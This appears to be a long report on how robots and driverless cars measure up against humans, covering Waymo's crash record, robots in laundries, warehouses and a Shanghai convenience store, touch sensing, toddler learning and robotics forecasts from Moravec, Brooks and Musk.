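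Jang found another possible source of bias in the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in just 7 of those crashes. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of descriptions, so their results may share some of this bias. But their 68% figure includes crashes regardless of who hit whom, so the problem mainly affects their finding that Waymo's cars rarely hit others from behind.

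### Better than which drivers?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo is clearly safer than the average driver on these streets, but narrow superhuman performance would mean beating the best drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

Waymo's lower rate of injury claims has little to do with its cars being newer. In a study of 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

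Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, there would have been about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, but the count could have been three by chance alone. Tucson.com's *Data* describes one death in the federal records, from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away.

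### Fourteen years to beat the average driver

In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. The first public driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo (2023) counted two crashes of the kind people normally report to the police in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about four at the average rate in the IIHS study, so the result was encouraging but could easily have been luck.

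The evidence became much stronger in October 2023, after 7.14 million driverless miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found a rate of police-reported crashes 55% below the human one. It had taken about 14 years to show that a driverless car could beat the average person at one activity. Someone driving 12,000 miles a year would need almost 600 years to cover 7.14 million miles, and that total excludes the miles Waymo drove in simulation or with a person at the wheel.

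Waymo also made the task easier than the one human drivers face. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that cars of this type work only in specific, mapped areas. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, which suggests that its cars drove more on slower streets. Each car has laser sensors and radar as well as cameras.

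When a Waymo car encounters a confusing scene, it can also request more information from a remote human helper. Waymo describes this as part of the reason it could expand safely. The crash record therefore measures the cars together with their human helpers, not a policy working alone.

According to Hindustan Times, Waymo trains its cars partly in simulations called world models, so they can practise for outlandish events that rarely occur on the road. Even so, in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. American safety investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

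One bad crash can also end a programme, however good its average safety record. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, and the car dragged the pedestrian along the road. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. A driverless car has to perform well on average and also avoid failures that the public won't forgive. A robot that lifts patients or cooks around children would probably face the same demand.

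### Folding laundry and packing orders for customers

Robots in laundries and warehouses have to handle objects all day, whereas a car mainly has to avoid touching them. Other companies have used Physical Intelligence's models for this kind of work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two of them: Weave, whose robot folds clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses.

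The laundry robot ran on its own 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*. The rest of the time, Weave's specialists helped it remotely until the folds were presentable. That would be about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour day. One specialist could look after 12 such robots if their requests for help never overlapped, but some would, so the practical number is lower.

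Ultra's robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, which would mean about 17 minutes of help in eight hours. RoboHorizon gives its speed as 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. An order may contain several items, so it could finish fewer packages than that. Neither company gives a person's speed at the same job, so the figures show that the robots can do useful work but not how they compare with a human worker.

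Autonomy scores also don't measure how often a robot needs help. A robot that needs one long intervention a day and one that needs a brief correction every ten minutes can both score 92%, although the second is much more tiresome to supervise. The 96.4% figure comes from a single shift that the companies chose to show.

Recordings of the robots' work helped them improve. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining, specialists had to step in half as often per load, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. Ultra's recordings also raised packing speed. The models at both sites had learned by copying demonstrations, without the Recap practice method, so these gains came from more relevant examples rather than from trial and error.

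Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a much wider group of outside users. In Utah, the company Actor's wheel loader, with nobody in the cab, scoops up material and tips it into a truck. Other users work in cooking, farming and manufacturing. The robot maker Almond spent four days adapting a model to smooth the edges of parts for its own robots.

The users mostly followed the same cycle of recording demonstrations, training the model, trying it on the robot, and using its failures to decide what to record next. These failures were often mundane, such as a garment turned inside out or an ingredient that kept falling off a scoop. Most of the robots depended on models running in distant data centres, and some had trouble with their network connections. The account is good evidence that one general model can serve very different machines. But it doesn't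 give success rates, and a person still had to notice each problem and demonstrate the solution.

### Twenty-four hours in a shop

In November 2026, AgiBot broadcast a live test in which six of its G2 robots staffed a convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours. The G2 has a humanlike upper body with two arms but moves on wheels. One robot greeted customers, two fetched products and looked after the shelves, and the others made coffee, ran the till and hot-food counter, and cleaned tables.

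Chip.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026) reports that the organizers deliberately made the robots' work harder by mixing ordinary cola with sugar-free, moving the chewing gum, and blocking the aisles with people and boxes. The robots could pick out the right products and get around the obstacles, but they also made mistakes.

| Task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 |
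| Fetching or delivering products | 369 |
| Checking or restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Preparing hot food | 126 |
| Total | 1,730 |

Almost 40% of the tasks were greeting or serving customers, which may have involved no handling. The other 1,047 tasks come to about nine an hour for each of the five remaining robots. That is slow if they were busy throughout, but they may have spent much of the night waiting for customers. The totals also leave out failed attempts, so they don't give a success rate.

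By AgiBot's own standards, four robots passed and two failed. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* describes how the cleaning robot came across a full bin on its route. It left the bin unemptied, rolled out of the shop and never returned. A human cleaner might also have ignored the bin, but would not have left the shop.

The restocking robot's failure was probably more important. The robot was too slow to notice which products were running out, and it could not keep up with sales. In most robot tests, somebody tells the robot what to do and then measures whether it can do it. In a shop, much of the work is noticing that a shelf is half empty and deciding that it matters, so a robot could score very well at putting bottles on shelves and still fail at this job.

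People may also have done more of the work than viewers saw. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) points out that AgiBot did not disclose how many people supported the robots or how much maintenance cost. The event was an advertisement as well as a test, though AgiBot deserves some credit for broadcasting the failures.

### Where the robots go

Few humanoids have regular jobs like these. The research firm Counterpoint found that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 were meant for research, entertainment or gathering data. Hindustan Times concludes that performing is effectively the only job humanoids do at scale. The sales figures therefore reflect demand for shows and training data more than how much work humanoids can do.

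Factories use huge numbers of robots, but mostly the older kind that repeat a programmed motion. China alone installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026). The paper describes a rough order in which robots become trustworthy, starting with factories, where layouts are fixed, then warehouses, then public places such as shops and hospitals, and finally homes. Asséo helps sell AgiBot's robots in Europe, so he has reason to be optimistic, but the order fits the other records. Ambi's parcel sorters have handled over 100 million packages, while AgiBot's shop robots struggled through one day.

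Robots are starting to work in homes as well. Tau Robotics in San Francisco charges $60 an hour for a humanoid to clean a customer's home. Its rival Asimov sends a human cleaner covered in sensors because it wants the recordings. The first three hours are free, and after that the price starts at $10 an hour. Both companies offer cleaning partly to collect data, so their prices don't show what a robot cleaner's work is worth.

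### Rare events and unknown causes

Long records matter because some failures are too rare to appear in a laboratory. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 5 million miles, so a 10,000-mile test would probably include none, even if the car were much more dangerous than a human driver. Robot hands do not yet have a record nearly as long as Waymo's. One warehouse shift or one day in a shop is also too short to show how performance changes as grippers and cables wear out. Hindustan Times notes that it is much easier to build a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years.

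But it is hard to tell from a long record why a robot got better. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. More driving experience may have helped, but Waymo also changed its software and expanded into new areas, and with only 16 crashes in 2023, the drop could be chance. Waymo's published comparison combines all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. The fleet experiment with phone packing lasted less than a day, but it gives clearer evidence that practice causes improvement because the researchers could compare the same policy before and after practice.

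Companies also usually give robots the jobs that robots are suited to. The Chinese retailer Hongqi Chain worked on a robotic sales system from 2025 but dropped it in July 2026 because it decided that the system wasn't ready for mass use and that further spending made no economic sense. Companies never even start such projects for most jobs. Nobody has a record of how well robots change a baby's nappy or repair a leaking pipe, so their success in laundries and warehouses is weak evidence about the other things an ordinary adult can do.

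## Comparison with human learning and the human body

Most adults who have never changed a nappy can learn how from one demonstration and a few attempts. Robots usually need hours of data to learn a similar task, and their hands have little sense of touch. Slow learning matters less for common jobs, because a skill that one robot has learned can be copied to thousands of others. But practice can't fix hardware limits, such as a gripper that is too wide or a battery that runs flat.

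### How much practice a toddler gets

Human learning looks quick partly because nobody remembers the slow part. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded how infants move when they play freely. According to Jarrett's *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (2012), they filmed 151 infants for an hour each in a playroom. The infants spent only about a third of the time moving, but those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Six hours a day at that rate would come to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

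The 96 robots that learned to pack phones practised for about 660 robot-hours. A toddler playing six hours a day would need 110 days to match that, and would take about 1.6 million steps and fall 11,000 times. The toddler is not obviously the faster learner in hours, but by then most toddlers can cross carpets, lawns and rooms they have never seen, and they have also been learning to talk. The robots could put one set of parts into one kind of box, and they had started with a policy that already succeeded 79% of the time.

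Hours are a crude measure of practice, though. Each packing attempt lasted about four minutes and gave only one piece of feedback, at the end, while a toddler gets feedback from every wobble. Toddlers' practice is also more varied, because they walk in short bursts along irregular paths. *Variety Wins* found that this variety helped simulated football-playing robots walk well.

Toddlers have trouble carrying knowledge over to a new way of moving. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced crawlers at 12 months can judge to within 2 degrees whether a slope is too steep for them. Babies of the same age who have just started walking step over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75% of trials, and an experimenter has to catch them. If the experimenter starts them on their hands and knees, about half the time they stand up and walk off the edge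 anyway.

Robots are therefore not unusual in having to relearn a task when they get new arms. But most adults who put on skates for the first time already know that skates make slopes dangerous.

### The head start from evolution

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) thinks that people give learning too much credit for what young animals can do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrows. He argues that most of these skills must come from the genome, because no learning method could produce them from so little experience.

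The genome can't contain a complete plan of the brain, however. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. The full wiring diagram would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is roughly half a million times more than the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that evolution has selected rules that let animals learn the right things quickly. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

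On this view, learning happens in two loops. Evolution improves the brain's wiring rules over millions of generations, and each animal learns within its lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do both jobs, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". A fair comparison between a robot's practice and a toddler's would therefore also count what evolution did for the toddler.

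Pretraining also gives robots a head start. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company attempted Benjie Holson's household challenges, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. A model already trained on many other robot tasks succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a model pretrained only on images and text never succeeded and got 9% of the way through a task on average.

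Evolution can't fully explain how quickly people learn new tasks, because they can learn tasks their ancestors never did, such as packing phones. Adults also draw on experience from childhood, but a 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the 500,000 hours of data that Generalist used to pretrain GEN-1. If only the number of hours mattered, a robot running GEN-1 should already learn new tasks faster than a person.

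It doesn't, and there are at least two possible reasons. A person's hours of experience may contain more useful information, since people feel what they touch and see the results of their own actions. Or the brain may have better learning rules. Zador's argument favors the second explanation. He suggests that having to fit everything into the genome may have selected for rules general enough to work for sight, hearing and much else. A robot inherits a whole trained network, with no such limit. π0.7's 5 billion numbers would take up about 10 GB at two bytes each, while the genome holds at most 1 GB. His idea is plausible, but nobody has shown that a tighter limit would make robots learn faster.

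The gap is narrowing for short tasks. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* announced a model that can learn a simple new task from one example without changing its network. gmagazine reports that the example lasts 3 to 12 seconds and that the robot then succeeded an average of 59% of the time across ten tasks. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. Most adults would probably do better on such easy tasks after one look, but a year earlier, a robot could do almost nothing with one example.

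Longer tasks are harder to judge. According to NVIDIA, Skild's S1 potted a plant 11 minutes after the team recorded a person doing it. That is about as quick as teaching a human helper. But NVIDIA confirms that S1's 66% score on unfamiliar tasks is a rate per step, so the robot may often fail to finish a long task.

### When slow learning matters

Slow learning matters less when a company has a large fleet of robots. Suppose an adult needs one hour to learn to pack phones. Training 10,000 adults takes 10,000 hours, because each has to learn separately. The fleet practised for 660 robot-hours, and the resulting policy would run on 10,000 identical robots as easily as on 96. In this example, 10,000 robots need less than a tenth of the practice that 10,000 people do, although someone also has to provide the demonstrations and judge the attempts.

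Long practice is harder to justify for a job that few people need. If a task takes 660 hours of practice and saves somebody five minutes each time, a robot has to do it 7,920 times before the time saved equals the time spent practicing. At once a day, that takes almost 22 years in one home, but less than a day across 10,000 homes. It therefore makes sense for a fleet to learn to load dishwashers this way, but much less sense for a robot to learn to open one family's broken garden gate.

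There may also be fewer suitable common jobs than this suggests. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) argues that conventional machines already do most of the tasks that would justify so much effort on a single job. Learning robots are left mostly with work that keeps changing. At a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a robot from Galbot took boxes off a shelf and dropped them into a chute, but the company had to retrain it whenever the warehouse stocked a new item, a change that a new human employee would handle with almost no adjustment.

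The difference can be large. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, one of the tasks in Holson's challenge, Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. In January 2026, Holson published a second, harder set of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announcement that a robot had solved any of them.

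People also learn during a job. Someone fitting kitchen cabinets discovers after an hour that a wall is crooked and changes the plan for the rest of the day. Physical Intelligence's latest model at the time could remember only about 15 minutes of what it had seen, which it stored as text. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning, so that robot companies can concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes. That division of labor may work for packing boxes, but in jobs like fitting cabinets, the person who discovers that the plan must change is usually the one doing the physical work.

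### Brooks's case for touch

Even a robot that learned as fast as a person would need the right data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba and several factory robots, argued that most humanoid makers were collecting the wrong data. He was mainly criticizing Figure and Tesla, which both planned to train humanoids on video of people using their hands.

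Brooks first argues that in the three best-known successes of machine learning (recognizing speech, labeling images and producing text), engineers had put the data into a useful form long before the learning started. Companies often describe these successes as learning from raw data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks borrow a structure that researchers found in the brains of cats and monkeys. Writing records language in a form that people can store and read later. Touch has no equivalent, since nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels and play it back to another hand.

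He then argues that people need that missing information. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in pressure. One type detects the tiny vibrations of an object that has started to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it.

Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round. Lighting it takes her four times as long, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

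The videos show that this woman relied on her fingertips, but they are weaker evidence about robots. She did eventually light the match without feeling in them. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that she had spent her whole life learning to handle things with feeling before she had to manage without it, and argued that a machine could learn the same task from different signals from the start.

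Another commenter mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her way of handling things is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. People in such jobs often have to find and identify things they can't see, like someone feeling for keys in a bag. Ordinary cameras can't help a robot do this, however much video it has trained on.

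Brooks is less convincing when he argues that robots learn the wrong kind of thing. He objects that a policy turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some newer systems already separate planning from movement. In π0.7, for example, a planner supplies the next step. These systems could also use touch if they had the sensors and the data.

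### Spreading peanut butter without feeling it

Brooks used Holson's challenges to illustrate how far robots had to go, but robots' success at them soon became the best evidence against him. Holson had chosen several because he thought they needed a sense of force or a hand with many fingers. Within three months, Physical Intelligence's robots had used cameras and two-fingered grippers to spread peanut butter, wipe a window, turn a key and turn a sock inside out. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

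A camera can replace touch when force leaves a visible trace, as when bread dents under a knife or peanut butter smears. Holson, writing in IEEE Spectrum, put basic laundry folding in a "sweet spot" for current methods, and Brooks quotes his reasons: the robot only has to pinch and release the cloth, it needs little force, and errors of 1 to 3 centimetres don't matter.

The robots still performed far worse than people. They failed almost half the time, and Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Their slowness probably has several causes, and Physical Intelligence had not used its practice methods to speed them up, so it is hard to compare them with the woman whose numb fingers made her four times slower.

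Brooks told one commenter that robots trained in the current way would not learn the tasks at all, and that he wasn't arguing about speed. That claim now looks too strong for the tasks on Holson's first list. Physical Intelligence's results don't refute Brooks's narrower point about video, because the company taught its robots by teleoperation. DYNA-2 is a better test of that point because it learned to turn a key mostly from human video, with at most ten hours of robot data.

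In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that a lack of intelligence, not a lack of good hardware, has held robots back. Their own results support this for many household tasks, but no amount of intelligence could solve two others. Their robots' gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool.

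### Giving robots a sense of touch

Several companies are adding touch anyway. Figure's Helix 02 model, released soon after robots completed Holson's first challenges, uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms. In one demonstration it carried out 61 actions over four minutes without help. Figure was one of the two companies Brooks had singled out for relying on video, so it seems to have moved somewhat toward his position.

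The hand blocks the view as it closes on an object, a basic problem with sight that the palm cameras address. The head of Touchlab, an Edinburgh company that develops artificial skin, makes this point in Smith's *Handle with care*. Rich Walker of Shadow Robot, which makes robot hands, adds that vision researchers had YouTube, while touch researchers have no comparable store of data. He says there isn't even an engineering science to tell designers what sensing a given object requires. Both men sell touch technology and have reason to stress its importance, but Brooks, who doesn't sell robot hands, describes the same shortage of data.

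Collecting the data is awkward because someone has to touch things in a way that a robot can record. A group at MIT fixes a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. When the wearer moves their fingers, the robot fingers move too, and sensors in them record the contact. The wearer feels resistance at the joints but not what the robot's skin is touching, so they lack some of the feedback that normally guides a human hand.

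Hands with many fingers also take a lot of practice to control. OpenAI trained its robot hand for about 13,000 simulated years before it solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. Learning methods have improved greatly since then, but a two-fingered gripper is still much easier to train.

### Hands, power and wear

By December 2026 the best robot hands had matched or surpassed human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity, according to Hindustan Times. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, points out that a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice that one object is slightly warmer than another. He expects such sensitivity to be difficult to build and to program.

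Brooks wrote that no humanlike robot hand had shown much dexterity in general, which seems to contradict the claim that the best ones match ours. The accounts may differ partly because they were written 15 months apart, and partly because they use "dexterity" in different senses. A robot hand's joints can move as freely as a person's even if the robot can't button a shirt. Brooks also wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Factory robots mostly use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

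Strength and speed are no longer the problem, since the strongest and fastest robot bodies far exceed human ones, as the sprinters in Beijing showed. But a robot strong enough for heavy labor can also hurt the people next to it, and one that walks can fall on them. Brooks explains that the danger grows with size. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by 8 (2³), so its motors need about 8 times the energy for the same movements. Its weight also falls from twice the height, so toppling releases about 16 times (2⁴) the energy. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

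Human legs also waste less energy. Tendons store some of the energy of each step and return it in the next, and a body built this way can almost walk by itself. Most humanoid robots have stiff legs and use powerful motors to keep their balance. Brooks acknowledges that Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, stores some energy as it walks, but he thinks most research on humanlike walking is not yet practical.

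A robot that wastes energy needs a bigger battery, which makes it heavier, so it uses even more energy to move. An adult eats about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, which contain about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. A humanoid that drew 500 watts would use that much in under five hours. For an eight-hour shift it would need 4 kilowatt-hours, or about 16 kilograms of lithium-ion cells at 250 watt-hours per kilogram. A factory can swap batteries or plug the robot in, but a robot working outdoors may not have that option.

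Robots also wear out without healing. Each time a joint moves, the wires running through it bend, and eventually they break. The American company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. An elbow that bends every five seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in just under five years, while a finger that bends every second would reach it in less than one. As prices fall, owners may be able to replace worn robots sooner. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan.

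### Which limits practice can remove

Having a person operate a robot remotely gives a rough idea of how much the robot's body limits it. In Positronic's March 2026 test, people were four times slower working through the robot's arm and controls than with their bare hands, and the best model was about five times slower than the people operating the robot.

Better training can remove the loss due to the policy, and by November the fastest model had overtaken the teleoperator on speed. Practice may also recover some of the fourfold loss, because a policy doesn't have to use clumsy remote controls, as *RL Token*'s network-cable robot showed. But eventually the arm can't move any faster or the gripper can't hold the item more securely, and then only a better robot will help.

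Other limits depend partly on skill and partly on hardware. Practice can make a humanoid fall less often, but it won't make the robot lighter when it falls. A robot can learn to work around a missing sense of touch, as the woman with numb fingertips did, but it may be slower or less reliable as a result. It can't learn to detect a hot pan, however much it practices, if it has no temperature sensor. Such a sensor would be cheap, though, and robots can also have senses that people lack, such as the cameras Ace uses to measure a ball's spin.

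A robot also doesn't have to copy the human body. Brooks expects future humanoids to have wheels, one to three arms, and perhaps cameras in their hands. A FedEx executive wants robots with extra elbows for unloading trucks. It is sometimes easier to change the object than to improve the robot's hand. Shippers have adopted soft packages that suction cups can grip quickly, which made handling easier without more dexterous robots.

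New hardware, however, requires new experience. A company that replaces its grippers with touch-sensitive hands can't add touch to the hundreds of thousands of hours it has already recorded. The robot could still learn from the old data where to reach and what to do next, but it would have to learn what a slipping glass feels like almost from scratch.

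## Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Nobody can calculate when robots will overcome these limits, so forecasts rely on expert judgment. In the 1950s, some experts expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two. Since then, forecasts have mostly been too early for robots that do chores and sometimes too late for narrower feats.

### Moravec's four generations

In 1999 Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, argued that robots were clumsy mainly because their computers were too weak. He used the retina to estimate how much computing power they needed. It detects edges and movements about 10 million times a second, and he knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer must therefore carry out

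10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so he estimated the whole brain's computing power at roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected four generations of robots as computers approached that figure. The table combines the computing power he gave in 1999 with the dates in his 1991 essay.

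| What the robot can do | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program for almost any simple chore | 5 billion | Lizard | 2000–2010 |
| Learn from reward and punishment | 100 billion | Mouse | 2010–2020 |
| Rehearse tasks in simulation | 5 trillion | Monkey | 2020–2030 |
| Reason and generalize | 100 trillion | Human | 2030–2040 |

The computing forecast has held up well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) expected a $1,000 computer to reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030. A gaming graphics card that costs about $2,000 can already do roughly that many simple arithmetic operations. But 100 trillion may not be the right estimate of what it takes to match the brain. Moravec's estimate rose from 1 trillion in 1974 to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, and the last increase came from comparing the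 volumes of retina and brain instead of counting neurons.

The robots themselves are behind Moravec's forecasts. In 1991 he thought that some of the first generation would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In 1999 he still expected such machines by 2010, but *Robots*, a later talk, moved the date to 2020. The same talk predicted robot vacuum cleaners between 2005 and 2010, which was about right, although early ones bounced around without making a map. At the end of 2026, no single robot can yet do almost all simple chores.

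Moravec's generations of robots also arrived out of order, since robots learned from rewards and practised in simulators before any could do general housework. He foresaw practice in simulation decades ahead, but he was wrong about the method. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the "well publicized fads" that work in demonstrations and then bog down on real problems.

Moravec also described what would count against his theory. If computers matched the brain's power and robots still could not master some human skill, brains might have an ability that computers lack. Computers have now reached his estimate of the brain's power, and robots still can't find keys in a bag by touch. But he allowed about ten years between sufficiently powerful computers and human-level robots, and robots may fail at this task because they lack touch sensors and data rather than some special property of brains.

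### What AI researchers expected

Surveys average out the quirks of individual forecasters. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, who on average expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. But averages can hide wide disagreement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes estimates that 17 researchers gave in the late 2010s of the chance that a machine could fold laundry within five years. The average was 42%, but individual estimates ranged from 0% to 100%.

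The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. The dates below are those by which respondents as a group gave a task at least an even chance of being feasible.

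| Task | What the machine must do | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | By 2033 | Folds well, but too slowly |
| 5 km race | Beat the fastest humans through city streets on two legs | By 2033 | Fast enough, but may need help after a fall |
| LEGO | Build any set from its instructions, without specialized hardware | By 2033 | Probably still out of reach |
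| House wiring | Wire a new home with only the information an electrician would get | About 2040 | Far off |

The running forecast was too cautious. At the average pace of Honor's half-marathon robot, 5 kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, while the fastest humans need more than 12 and a half. The robot fell near the end of that race, so its reliability is in doubt.

The laundry forecast could still prove right. Amin and colleagues gave their robot up to 200 seconds per T-shirt, far longer than a shop employee takes. But practice has made robots much faster at other tasks, and the survey's definition allows a lab a year of work.

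Being able to build any LEGO set is harder than it sounds because some sets have thousands of pieces. A robot that placed each piece correctly 99.9% of the time, and couldn't repair its mistakes, would finish a 1,000-piece set only 37% of the time (0.999^1000).

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Respondents expected that machines would be able to wire a house after 17 years and solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, after 27. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, about 24 years earlier than forecast. This may not strictly count, because the milestone required a machine to work without human help. Even so, the respondents seem to have put the two tasks in the wrong order, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

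The wording of the questions also changed the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the group gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others about every *occupation*, which should mean nearly the same thing, and that group gave an even chance by 2116. One possible reason is that "occupation" made people think of physical work. For the task question, the even-odds date was 17 years away when researchers named a year for each probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for each year. The forecasts are therefore only a rough guide. They also predate almost all the practice experiments on large robot models, so they are a poor record of what researchers think now.

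### Brooks's and Musk's dates

Rodney Brooks made a set of dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In mid-2026 he declared two of the robotics predictions correct 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot on the market would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry packages from a van into a house. He wrote that no robot had reliably demonstrated even one of those care tasks.

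He now thinks he was too optimistic about some chores. He had expected a robot that could get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, to go on sale no earlier than 2030. As of mid-2026, he knew of no laboratory demonstration of one. He complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes partly address that complaint, but the results don't show whether its robot can manage steps.

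A "no earlier than" prediction is fairly easy to get right, because it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks's clearest miss was his prediction that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in its area before 2032. Brooks (2026) concedes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early.

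Brooks doesn't count that as a full miss, because remote staff help the cars. He has a point, since during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked for human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections. But most passengers would say they had ridden in a driverless taxi. Brooks was also generous to himself when he counted language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, since they are deep learning networks. His record is better on robots that handle objects and help people, where he has decades of experience, than on driverless taxis.

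Elon Musk makes riskier predictions, because he usually sets a deadline. In October 2025 he announced that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60. He also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it in none of them. In Austin, a Tesla employee still sat in the front of cars carrying paying customers.

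Other executives besides Musk also promised self-driving cars too soon. Brooks has tracked 20 dated predictions by industry executives, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He judges strictly, but the executives' dates were much too early even by a lenient standard. As reported in Hindustan Times, Musk's claim that robots like Tesla's Optimus will bring an age of "amazing abundance" has no date, so it can't be scored in that form.

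### The range of forecasts today

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the California robotics lab Pantograph, has made one of the shortest current forecasts. He expects that in less than two years, by late 2028, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. According to Hindustan Times, his reason is that existing AI is already clever enough to combine dexterous movements into complex tasks, once a robot can reliably perform a series of them.

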